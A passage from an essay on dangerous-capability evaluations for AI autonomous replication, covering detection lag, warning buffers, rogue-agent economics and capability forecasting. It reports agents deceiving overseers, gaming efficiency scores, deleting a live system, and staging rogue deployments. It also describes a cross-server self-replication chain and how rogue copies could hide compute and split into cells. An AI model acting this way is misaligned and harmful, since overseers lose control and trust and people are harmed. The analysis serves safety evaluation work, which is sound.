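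Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators with a fixed budget to divide it between tests near the estimated frontier, which track the trend, and harder tests, which limit how late a detection can be. They also advise starting soon, since evaluators who delay have to build more tests in less time, with less data for deciding how difficult those tests should be. By this standard, METR's 2024 suite seems to have too few hard tasks, with only one or two in each of its top two levels.

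The same authors doubt that developers will follow such advice under competition. In one of their simulations, developers pay for many new tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates of danger seem accurate and even improve. Then models outgrow the tests just past the threshold, where the chance of detecting the crossing is very low. Years of accurate results could make this worse by persuading people that they understand the danger well.

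Competition can also lead developers to disregard a warning that arrives on time, so that even a short detection lag provides no protection. Bova and colleagues describe developers who dismiss early signs of danger as false positives and then, as a release date approaches, put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

The numbers in the model are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered using the results of real evaluations instead, but found no good way to convert pass rates on a set of tasks into a sensitivity. Nobody can therefore say whether today's tests for ARA resemble the strong case or the weak one. A lag of 1.5 steps also can't be converted into months without assuming how long a step takes.

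A single scale also can't show that moderate abilities may be more dangerous together than any of them is alone. The model leaves out false alarms too, which makes testing look better than it is, because more sensitivity is then always an improvement. In practice, a more sensitive test may also flag harmless AI systems more often, and people may learn to ignore it.

### How much notice a buffer buys

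Bova and colleagues model the detection lag as a distance in ability, so it uses up the same share of the buffer however fast models improve. Real evaluators also lose time in ways that don't depend on the pace of progress, mainly by waiting for the next test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, notes that evaluators set buffers partly because they can't run tests constantly.

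A short calculation combines the two kinds of delay. It comes from no published source, and its inputs are only illustrative. Suppose that ability grows exponentially, as measured by the time horizon, and let:

- *D* be the time it takes the horizon to double;
- *K* be the buffer ratio, meaning the horizon at the danger threshold divided by the horizon at the alert threshold;
- *I* be the interval between tests;
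- *E* be the understatement factor, meaning the true horizon divided by the one that tests show.

A model needs log₂ *K* doublings to cross the buffer. Because tests understate its horizon, it is already log₂ *E* doublings past the alert threshold when a test could first show this. In the worst case, it reaches that point just after a test, and the evaluators don't look again for a full interval. So

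$$\text{lead time} = D\log_2 K - I - D\log_2 E$$

This is the left-hand side of the inequality in the first section, with the last two terms making up the detection lag.

This example assumes a fourfold buffer, tests every three months and an understatement factor of 1.5, so the measured horizon is two thirds of the true one. The doubling times in the table are within the range of published estimates.

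| Doubling time | Time to cross the buffer | Lost to understatement | Lost to waiting | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.0 months | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.9 months |
| 4 months | 8.0 months | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 months |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 months |

Between the first row and the last, the doubling time falls by a little more than half, but the lead time falls by more than four fifths because the wait for the next test stays at three months. With a doubling time of about two months, the lead time would be zero.

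If adequate protection takes six months to put in place, as in the invented timeline in the first section, the warning comes in time only in the first row, and by less than a month. The average wait for a test is only half an interval, which adds a month and a half to each figure, but the last two rows still fall short of six months.

Lead time also shrinks sharply when tests understate a model's horizon. If they show only a third of the true horizon, there is no lead time even with a doubling time of 7 months. With a doubling time of 4 months, the warning comes more than a month after the model has passed the danger threshold.

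### Buying the notice back

The obvious reply is that evaluators can change the numbers they control. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) agrees with Barnett and Thiergart that tests may significantly understate a model's abilities, but argues that decision makers can treat the results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. In the calculation above, that means a larger *K*, with more frequent tests to reduce *I*.

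More frequent testing helps most when progress is fast, but even continuous testing would not recover the time lost to understatement. With a doubling time of 89 days, a fourfold buffer would last 5.8 months. Understatement would take up 1.7 of those months, leaving 4.1 months of notice.

A wider buffer has no such limit. These are the ratios that would give six months of notice with the same understatement:

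| Doubling time | Buffer needed with tests every 3 months | Buffer needed with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 4 months | 7.1-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 89 days | 12.7-fold | 7.9-fold |

If the danger threshold were at tasks that take a human 80 hours, a 3.7-fold buffer would put the alert threshold at about 22 hours and a 12.7-fold buffer would put it at about 6 hours. The arithmetic shows only that warnings will come late if developers choose a buffer for slow progress and progress then speeds up. A developer could instead promise a buffer of a fixed number of months, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions alongside buffers in effective compute. But somebody would still have to forecast the doubling time to turn months into an alert threshold.

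*Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify calling a model safe, agrees that arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe can be strong when the margin is large. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause one however cleverly someone uses it. But a wide margin becomes harder to keep as models approach dangerous capabilities. The paper rates these arguments as weak for future systems, because models able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also be able to replicate profitably on the internet.

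A wide buffer causes false alarms. If a developer prepares for a doubling time of 89 days and adopts the 12.7-fold buffer, but the doubling time is actually 7 months, the alarm comes about 18 months before the danger. Protection that takes six months would be ready a year early. If the developer paused training or held back a model, it would lose a year of revenue and its customers would lose a year of use. Some alarms would also be about models that never become dangerous, because progress stalls or the long tasks in the test turn out to have little to do with ARA.

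How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies a rule that Chow published in 1957, under which the best alarm threshold falls as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, one should raise the alarm once the odds of danger reach 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. Of the alarms raised at that probability, 99 in 100 would be false, but the policy would still be right.

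For catastrophic risks, this favors a sensitive alarm, but that conclusion depends on what response the alarm triggers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that being caught unprepared is far worse than building evaluation infrastructure too early. That is easy to accept, since tests cost little compared with training a frontier model. A similar claim about a long pause is harder to accept, because a developer that pauses could lose its lead over competitors that don't.

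One way to make false alarms less disruptive is to have two alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses how a government-led AI project could be run safely, recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause. A false alarm at the lower level would lead to little more than a report and some further tests, so evaluators could set that level very low. This gives people more time to prepare for a pause, but it shortens the response only if they act on the report.

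Barnett and Thiergart also want conservative red lines, and they expect strong economic and political pressure once a model crosses one. A developer might apply a quick and incomplete fix, or argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify a halt. This second excuse becomes more plausible the lower the line is, because the model that crosses it will look further from causing harm. They therefore want developers to keep to a red line until the developers can make a stronger and more principled case that the model is safe.

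A buffer doesn't help if the dangerous ability arrives together with the easier ones that were supposed to precede it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a common cause, such as a breakthrough in elicitation, could produce both at once. The kind of jump that worried Kinniment and colleagues, whether from a new model or better scaffolding, seems more plausible than a model that can run a business and a fleet of servers but can't do any of the simpler tasks involved. After such a jump, the developer might already be using the model internally when the first worrying result comes in. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart argue that test results shouldn't be the only trigger for precautions, and that developers should strengthen their security before any warning.

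## The case that these tests watch the wrong danger

Some researchers doubt an assumption behind the dispute over lead time, that an early enough alarm about resource acquisition warns of the danger people most need to prepare for. An agent running on its developer's servers, or inside a bank or a ministry, doesn't need to earn money or find a computer. If it can do serious harm from there, an alarm that comes a year before ARA may still come after the damage.

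Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, compare two dangers. In one, an agent escapes and accumulates resources, which requires abilities that current systems haven't fully shown. In the other, an institution gives an agent access to powerful systems and the agent misuses or mishandles it, which requires only existing abilities. They imagine a defense ministry's logistics agent that reroutes supplies to improve its efficiency scores and explains itself well enough to satisfy its overseers. The ministry discovers the problem when fighting starts and its forward positions are short of supplies. A real but much smaller case occurred in December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. No ARA test would have helped, because the agent used only the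 access it already had.

ARA tests concentrate on escaped agents, which outsiders have a better chance of spotting than agents that misuse access they were given. An escaped agent has to move data, rent computers and pay for them. Outsiders can in principle notice this, although the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed found such activity hard to tell apart from ordinary automated traffic. When an agent misuses access it was given, all its activity is authorized, and outsiders see only later effects such as odd purchasing records.

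### From one copy to many

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR described how an escape might play out, from a model's proliferation, for instance through theft or open release, to a large population of copies. The analysis treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Yet METR gave a specific threshold for replication lower priority than general autonomy and adaptation.

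The agent first needs an income. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asks whether the agent can keep earning enough to pay for a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, if one costs $1 an hour.

Small differences in hourly earnings can determine whether an agent multiplies quickly, slowly or not at all. Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy costs $1.50 an hour to run, which is within the range that Air and colleagues give for renting one suitable chip. Starting another copy takes a week's rent in advance, or $252. A copy that earns $2 an hour saves $12 a day and can pay for a second copy after 21 days. If every copy does the same, one becomes about 1,000 in seven months. A copy that earns $1.60 an hour needs 105 days to fund the next, so reaching 1,000 takes almost three years. A copy that earns $1.40 an hour can't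 cover its rent, so the agent eventually runs out of money.

A small improvement in earning power is therefore enough to turn a failing business into one that grows exponentially. A graded test could show how close an agent is to breaking even by reporting its earnings as a percentage of its costs, which would be 93% for the agent that earns $1.40.

Honest work may never cover those costs. Companies can run the same models as agents, with a legal identity and no need to hide, and competition between them should push the price of AI labor down toward the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent with higher costs would make no profit. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that commits fraud or steals its computing power.

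An agent with money then has to spend it on computing power without attracting attention. It could rent from providers that barely check their customers' identity, recruit people to buy gaming chips in shops, or have someone set up a fake startup as a front. To survive a crackdown, it could split into dozens or hundreds of cells that share no accounts or suppliers, so that finding one doesn't expose the others. In the example of the agent that earns $2 an hour, the authorities would have to shut down half of all copies every three weeks to keep the population from growing.

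Skeptics reply that the more copies there are, the easier they are to find. A group that spends millions of dollars on computing power looks like a large criminal organization, which the police have many ways to detect. Both sides can be right, because rogue agents of roughly human ability might be very hard to eliminate and still never acquire more than a small share of the world's chips.

A small, persistent population of AI copies could kill people, but it would probably have to keep improving to become a catastrophe. The skeptics have a better argument here, because the copies would have to match the progress of leading developers with far fewer chips while hiding from everybody. This argument seems to hold even in the "Rogue Replication Timeline", a version of *AI 2027* written to dramatize the threat, where the rogue population gets its biggest upgrade from somebody else's research.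 In the story, whose numbers are invented, copies of openly released models multiply from mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. The next big increase, to around a million, comes after China steals a stronger model called Agent-2, which then leaks and replaces most of the earlier copies.

This is a reason to care more about general ability than about replication itself. ARA became popular among evaluators largely because it is concrete and should correlate with other dangers that are harder to measure. But many competent software engineers could rent servers and keep them running, whereas some of the other dangers require expert hacking or original research. A model could pass the ARA threshold while it is still far from being able to do either.

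### What might arrive before ARA

Automated AI research could change the pace of everything else. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets two thresholds for it. A developer reaches the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Agents reach the second, potentially higher threshold when they could improve themselves or other models to catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether this will happen, since improvement through software alone, with limited computing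 power, may turn out to be impossible.

In this account, replication outside the developer matters mostly after that. An agent that copied itself onto the internet could keep improving, but it might become extremely dangerous only months or years later. Tests of research ability would then give earlier warning than ARA tests.

Automated research could also leave too little time to respond after an ARA alarm has sounded. In the first section's timeline, the alarm gave eight months of notice and protection took six. If automated research doubled the speed of progress three months after the alarm, the remaining five months would shrink to two and a half, and the protection would be ready two weeks late. People are unlikely to speed up to match. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not accelerate along with AI. Clymer and colleagues think that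 most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls tracking this acceleration "a top priority" and describes a randomized trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. When they were allowed to use AI tools, their tasks took 19% longer, though they believed the tools had made them faster. The 19% figure is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. But the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with one indicator that Clymer and colleagues suggest, which is how helpful a developer's technical staff say the agents are.

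Serious cyber attacks may also come before ARA. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, sets separate thresholds for the two. A model reaches the cyber threshold if, for instance, it makes finding unknown software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. It reaches the ARA threshold if it could keep itself running through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on any number of copies of itself.

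Whether an agent becomes a dangerous hacker before it reaches ARA depends on which crimes it needs to support itself. If it needs sophisticated break-ins, it will be a dangerous hacker first, and hacking tests should give the earlier warning. If simple scams bring in enough money, it could reach ARA while it is still a mediocre hacker, so a low score on a hacking test would be poor evidence that it can't support itself.

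The developer's computers are the third place where trouble might start. An agent there already has chips, electricity and often its own code, and the developer pays for all of it. Clymer and colleagues worry that agents could use computing power meant for experiments to look for ways around the monitoring, or to prepare copies of themselves to run on other machines.

METR studied this possibility with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the four developers' agents could launch a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates without any human knowing about it or allowing it, and that they might have a motive to do so. It also found that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.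 The agents were notably weak at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an adversary would do. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

If this danger comes first, the main tests should measure stealth, sabotage and propensity, and an agent's inability to rent a server is nearly irrelevant. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also reported that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This suggests that, for now, agents are more likely to do damage during an ordinary task than to deliberately try to become independent.

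An agent inside a developer or another institution could also start acquiring unauthorized resources outside it. Bollinger and colleagues want monitors to watch for this transition in particular. An ARA test would help measure how much worse an incident could get, even if it came too late to warn that the incident was beginning.

### The case that ARA is neglected

Segerie draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He argued in 2024 that people discuss autonomous replication too little, and that everyone working on AI safety should make a nonproliferation treaty one of their main proposals. He worries that once agents can copy themselves, hide and resist shutdown, people can no longer reverse the process. His personal estimate was a 60% chance that this would lead to a gradual loss of control, though he doesn't expect the first replicating agents to cause extinction.

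Other dangers may arrive sooner, but developers and governments could still respond to some of them by stopping development. Epiphanie Gedeon, who defended the essay in the discussion of it, pointed out that a pause might still work after developers have made great progress toward superintelligence. But nobody can recall an agent that is already loose, even if it can barely adapt at first.

Selection could then make the survivors harder to deal with. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes it, copies that hide better, earn more or resist interference will replace those that don't. Nobody has to intend this, but the copies must differ from one another and selection needs enough time. Skeptics answer that such selection is much slower than deliberate design, so developers' models would stay far ahead of the copies.

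They add that a world capable of pausing AI development could easily restrict rogue agents as well, but this would probably not be so easy. Leading developers have offices, employees and large data centers, so a government knows where to send its inspectors. A network of rogue agents running in small cells across many countries has none of these. The argument that rogue agents will fall behind is also weakest during a successful pause, because they no longer have to keep up with advancing developers.

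Kinniment and colleagues left escape out of their threshold to account for models whose weights are stolen or openly released. These cases make the argument for ARA tests even stronger. An ARA test is therefore one of the last useful warnings for a developer about to publish a model's weights, and it has to come before release.

### An agent that can hack but cannot pay its way

Suppose that an agent is good at breaking into computers but can't earn a dollar. Air and colleagues tested something close to this. They told agents to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. The Claude agents copied Qwen, a model with public weights, because they had no access to their own. Leaving out the runs in which the agent refused, the results were:

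| Model | Released | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 |

On these easy targets, models could hack servers about nine months before copying became reliable. This supports the view that ARA tests focus on the wrong danger, or at least on one that comes later. An intruder with full control of a server can steal its data or shut it down without installing anything. Evaluators who waited for reliable copying, let alone for an agent that could pay rent, would have warned of the danger well after break-ins began to succeed.

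But the same experiment also supports the other side, because the agent never needed money. In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to a small Qwen model on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy attacked a third machine in Finland, and the next copy attacked a fourth in India. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, until the researchers stopped it.

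This is a problem for ARA tests, which rely on a list of necessary abilities that includes earning money. An agent that fails to earn money doesn't count as capable of ARA, even if it can steal many computers. It would also fall short of the framework threshold quoted above, which mentions the proceeds of cybercrime. A zero on the money tasks therefore doesn't prove that an agent can't spread.

But the experiment made stealing computers much easier than it would be in practice. The prompt named the target, each server had one planted weakness and no real defenses, and all of them had the right chips. Few servers reachable over the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones among them is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild. They didn't test whether agents can find them.

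Owners would also take their machines back. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, while each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every stolen machine lasted 10 days, each copy would have to capture one new machine in that time to keep the population steady, and more than one to make it grow. The number of suitable machines such an agent can find and hold in 10 days would be a far better early warning than its income.

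## Whether progress can be extrapolated

An agent's income and the number of machines it can capture give early warning only if they rise gradually. The case for graded tests assumes that they do, though METR had not verified this in 2024. Evaluators have since tested many more models, and the target dates of several forecasts have passed.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argues that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict such an ability.

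Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how the tests are scored, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. If a test gives credit only for an exactly right answer, a model can improve steadily and still score zero. But the probability a model assigns to each correct word or word fragment rises smoothly and predictably as models grow.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied smooth measures to partly trained models answering exam questions, but scores still began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), by contrast, programs trained to predict models' scores on a large collection of tasks often overestimated them, and in several cases predicted a jump that never came.

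Showing that a sudden jump in ARA performance is an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring is only mildly comforting to evaluators, because success at ARA in the real world is also all-or-nothing. An agent that almost gets a copy of itself running still has no copy. An underlying measure that improves gradually helps only if someone is tracking it.

### Why the whole jumps when the parts creep

The multiplication behind the earlier example of 24 tasks in a row can also make a score jump. This is what it gives for 20 steps, if success at each one doesn't depend on the others:

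| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 90% to 99% at each step looks like a modest improvement, but success at the whole task rises by 70 percentage points.

Tests of the parts therefore give earlier warning than tests of the whole. At 80% per step, an evaluator who ran the whole task ten times would probably see ten failures, while a test of single steps would show that the agent already succeeds at most of them. Tests of the parts are also easier to extrapolate. If the failure rate per step halves with each new model, from 20% to 10% to 5%, success at the whole task rises from 1% to 12% to 36%. An evaluator who drew a straight line through the first two whole-task scores would expect only 23% from the third model, while one who had noticed the halving would expect 36%.

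*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models. Nineteen models attempted multi-step reasoning puzzles. Scores on whole puzzles stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose sharply. The researchers used the fourteen weaker models to predict how the five best would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, which in one set of puzzles was a simple division. The weaker models could presumably divide, but by then they had made too many errors to get the last step right.

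The copying experiment by Air and colleagues shows a similar jump on a task much closer to ARA. If the task consisted of twenty independent steps, an increase in the success rate at each step from about 91% to 99% would produce the change from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

### Where the multiplication fails

Real steps are neither equally hard nor independent, and this matters for how far ahead the parts can warn.

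Suppose an agent attempts a 20-step task and succeeds 99% of the time at 19 of the steps but only 10% of the time at the other. Its average success rate per step is about 95%. If every step had that rate, the agent would have a 33% chance of completing the task, but its actual chance is 8%. Once a new model succeeds 99% of the time at the difficult step too, the chance rises to 82%, although the average rises by only about four points. Evaluators who want to anticipate such jumps have to report the success rate on the worst step as well as the average.

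Retrying failed steps can sharply raise an agent's chance of finishing a task, even when its first-try score on each step doesn't change. If an agent succeeds at 90% of steps, notices each failure and retries once with the same chance of success, it completes 99% of them. Its chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%. A test that scores isolated steps on the first try wouldn't measure this ability.

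METR's data allow a rough check of whether the steps in a task succeed or fail independently. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If longer tasks were just longer chains of similar, independent steps, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than independent steps would imply, and the agent fails more short tasks and passes more long ones.

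Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third. The average success rate over many such tasks can rise smoothly even as the model switches from always failing to always succeeding at each one.

This makes a smooth average a limited guide to ARA, which is closer to a single task than to a large collection. METR's fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so with GPT-5's figures, a model should pass a fifth of tasks 5.5 times as long as its horizon and fail a fifth of tasks 5.5 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a 5.5-fold increase takes about ten months. Even a perfect forecast of the average horizon could therefore be ten months too late or too early for a particular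 task, which is longer than the lead times calculated earlier.

### METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the longest-running measure of what agents can do. Its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs each agent six times on each task.

Estimates of the doubling time have been falling. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that it might have shortened since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt calculated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that put the figure at roughly 3.6 months by November 2026.

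The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a similar result. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of about five points on the index has accompanied one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two estimates of the index's growth, 14 points a year from Epoch AI and 16.4 from OpenAI's internal version. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double about every 4.3 or 3.7 months.

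The trend is much clearer than any single point on it. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart. Errors in the human completion times matter less. METR (2026) estimated very roughly that correcting them could lower the top models' 50% horizons by about 30%, or two months of progress.

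The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

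Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next major update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have roughly tripled between the notice and the update. An alert threshold of, say, 20 hours would have been hard to apply during that time, even though the trend hadn't broken.

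### One release ahead

A simple way to judge the trend is to use it to project a later model's horizon from that of an earlier leading model. The table does this with the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper and the four months typical of later estimates. Gaps between releases are approximate. GPT-5 starts the second row at 3 hours because METR's larger suite raised its score.

| Starting model | Later model | Gap | If horizons double every 7 months | If they double every 4 months | Measured |
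|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 1.5 hours | GPT-5 | 3.7 months | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.3 hours |
| GPT-5, 3 hours | GPT-5.2 | 4 months | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.2, 6 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 7.3 hours | 8.5 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | GPT-6 Astra | 7 months | 24 hours | 40 hours | about a work week |

Progress on this measure was smooth enough that extrapolating from the latest model, using either doubling time, predicted the next result to within about a factor of two. No release was ten times better than the trend implied. This is decent evidence for the third step in the case for graded tests, at least for averages over many software tasks.

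The four-month column looks more accurate than it should, because researchers estimated that doubling time partly from these same models. Someone who started from GPT-5's 3 hours in August 2025 and applied the published seven-month doubling time would have expected about 11 hours by September 2026. The measured figure was nearly four times that. An error of this size would use up the whole fourfold buffer in the earlier calculation of lead time, even though each step looked unremarkable.

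### Self-replication and hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 frontier systems, tracks abilities closer to ARA. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 tests of self-replication skills, which cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

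A straight line between those two results rises by about two percentage points a month, which would put a model released three months later at around 66%. That is a usable forecast of the average, but two results aren't enough to tell how smooth progress was between them. AISI warns against reading the report as a forecast.

The average also doesn't show which stage is holding agents back. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and stay there. Suppose an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages. It would complete all four 13% of the time. At 90% per stage, it would do so 66% of the time. A rise in the average from 60% to 90% could therefore make an agent about five times as likely to complete the whole chain. Because models are weakest at the later stages,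 those are the ones to watch.

AISI's hacking trend stopped matching new results much sooner than METR's trend did. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

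Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would have led to forecasts far below what later models achieved. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months later, that task length would have grown to 29 minutes if it doubled every eight months, or 45 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. The real trend line could have been somewhat higher, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacker of its day. But Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take an expert more than eight hours, and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of them.

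AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This is a sensible check on whether the past trend is real, but it can't show whether the next model will follow that trend. AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

Models can also improve between releases. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it on a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators who test only when a model gets a new name could miss such an improvement.

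### Forecasts that have come due

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 language models. The method they then used predicts a model's general strength from its release date, and its benchmark score from that strength. Strength is measured by ratings based on people's comparisons of models' answers. They forecast that in early 2026, agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, if their builders had put a lot of work into drawing out the models' abilities. They forecast 54% for general-purpose agents with little of that work.

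The forecasts are for the same date but differ by 33 points because of the work put into the agent. Someone could forecast the next model's strength perfectly and still be far off about what people will do with it. Pimpale and colleagues said the method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models think for longer.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made the more demanding forecast that the best score on SWE-bench would reach 85% by the end of that August. By then the best score was about 75%, as a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out, up from roughly 64% when the scenario appeared. Progress was about half as fast as forecast.

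A commenter in the same thread noted that the scenario's fastest curve had models reaching an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see any model reaching eight times that that year. But by Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted.

Other forecasts missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but found that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic was much higher. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made predictions for the whole of 2026 on 14 January. Less than two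 months later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, though it could still come within the forecast period.

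These cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and too many of them come from people with strong views about AI. But they are evidence against setting a buffer from one person's best guess, because the forecasters knew the field well and were still often wrong about the speed of progress within a year.

### From software tasks to ARA

Even a correct forecast of METR's horizon would not show how that horizon relates to ARA. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. An agent that has to click through a bank's registration pages may be limited by the shorter horizon. At four months per doubling, that horizon would lag the one for software tasks by about two years if both improve at the same rate.

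METR also cites OpenAI's tests on paid freelance programming jobs, in which the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Since price should roughly track hours of work, an agent's time horizon may be a poor guide to its likely income.

METR's tasks also differ from ARA in ways that METR itself listed and that Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*. None of the tasks involve other agents, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. A rogue agent would face all three: competitors and pursuers, a small budget, and accounts that a provider can close after one suspicious payment. The horizon therefore seems to overestimate how close models are to ARA. Witkin goes further and says that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks, which seems too strong given how regularly scores have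 risen.

Data from real work are mixed. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on its own research tasks had risen since March from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take 4 to 8 hours. The agents now do better at the longer tasks than they did at the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can handle at this modest level of reliability has more than doubled. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

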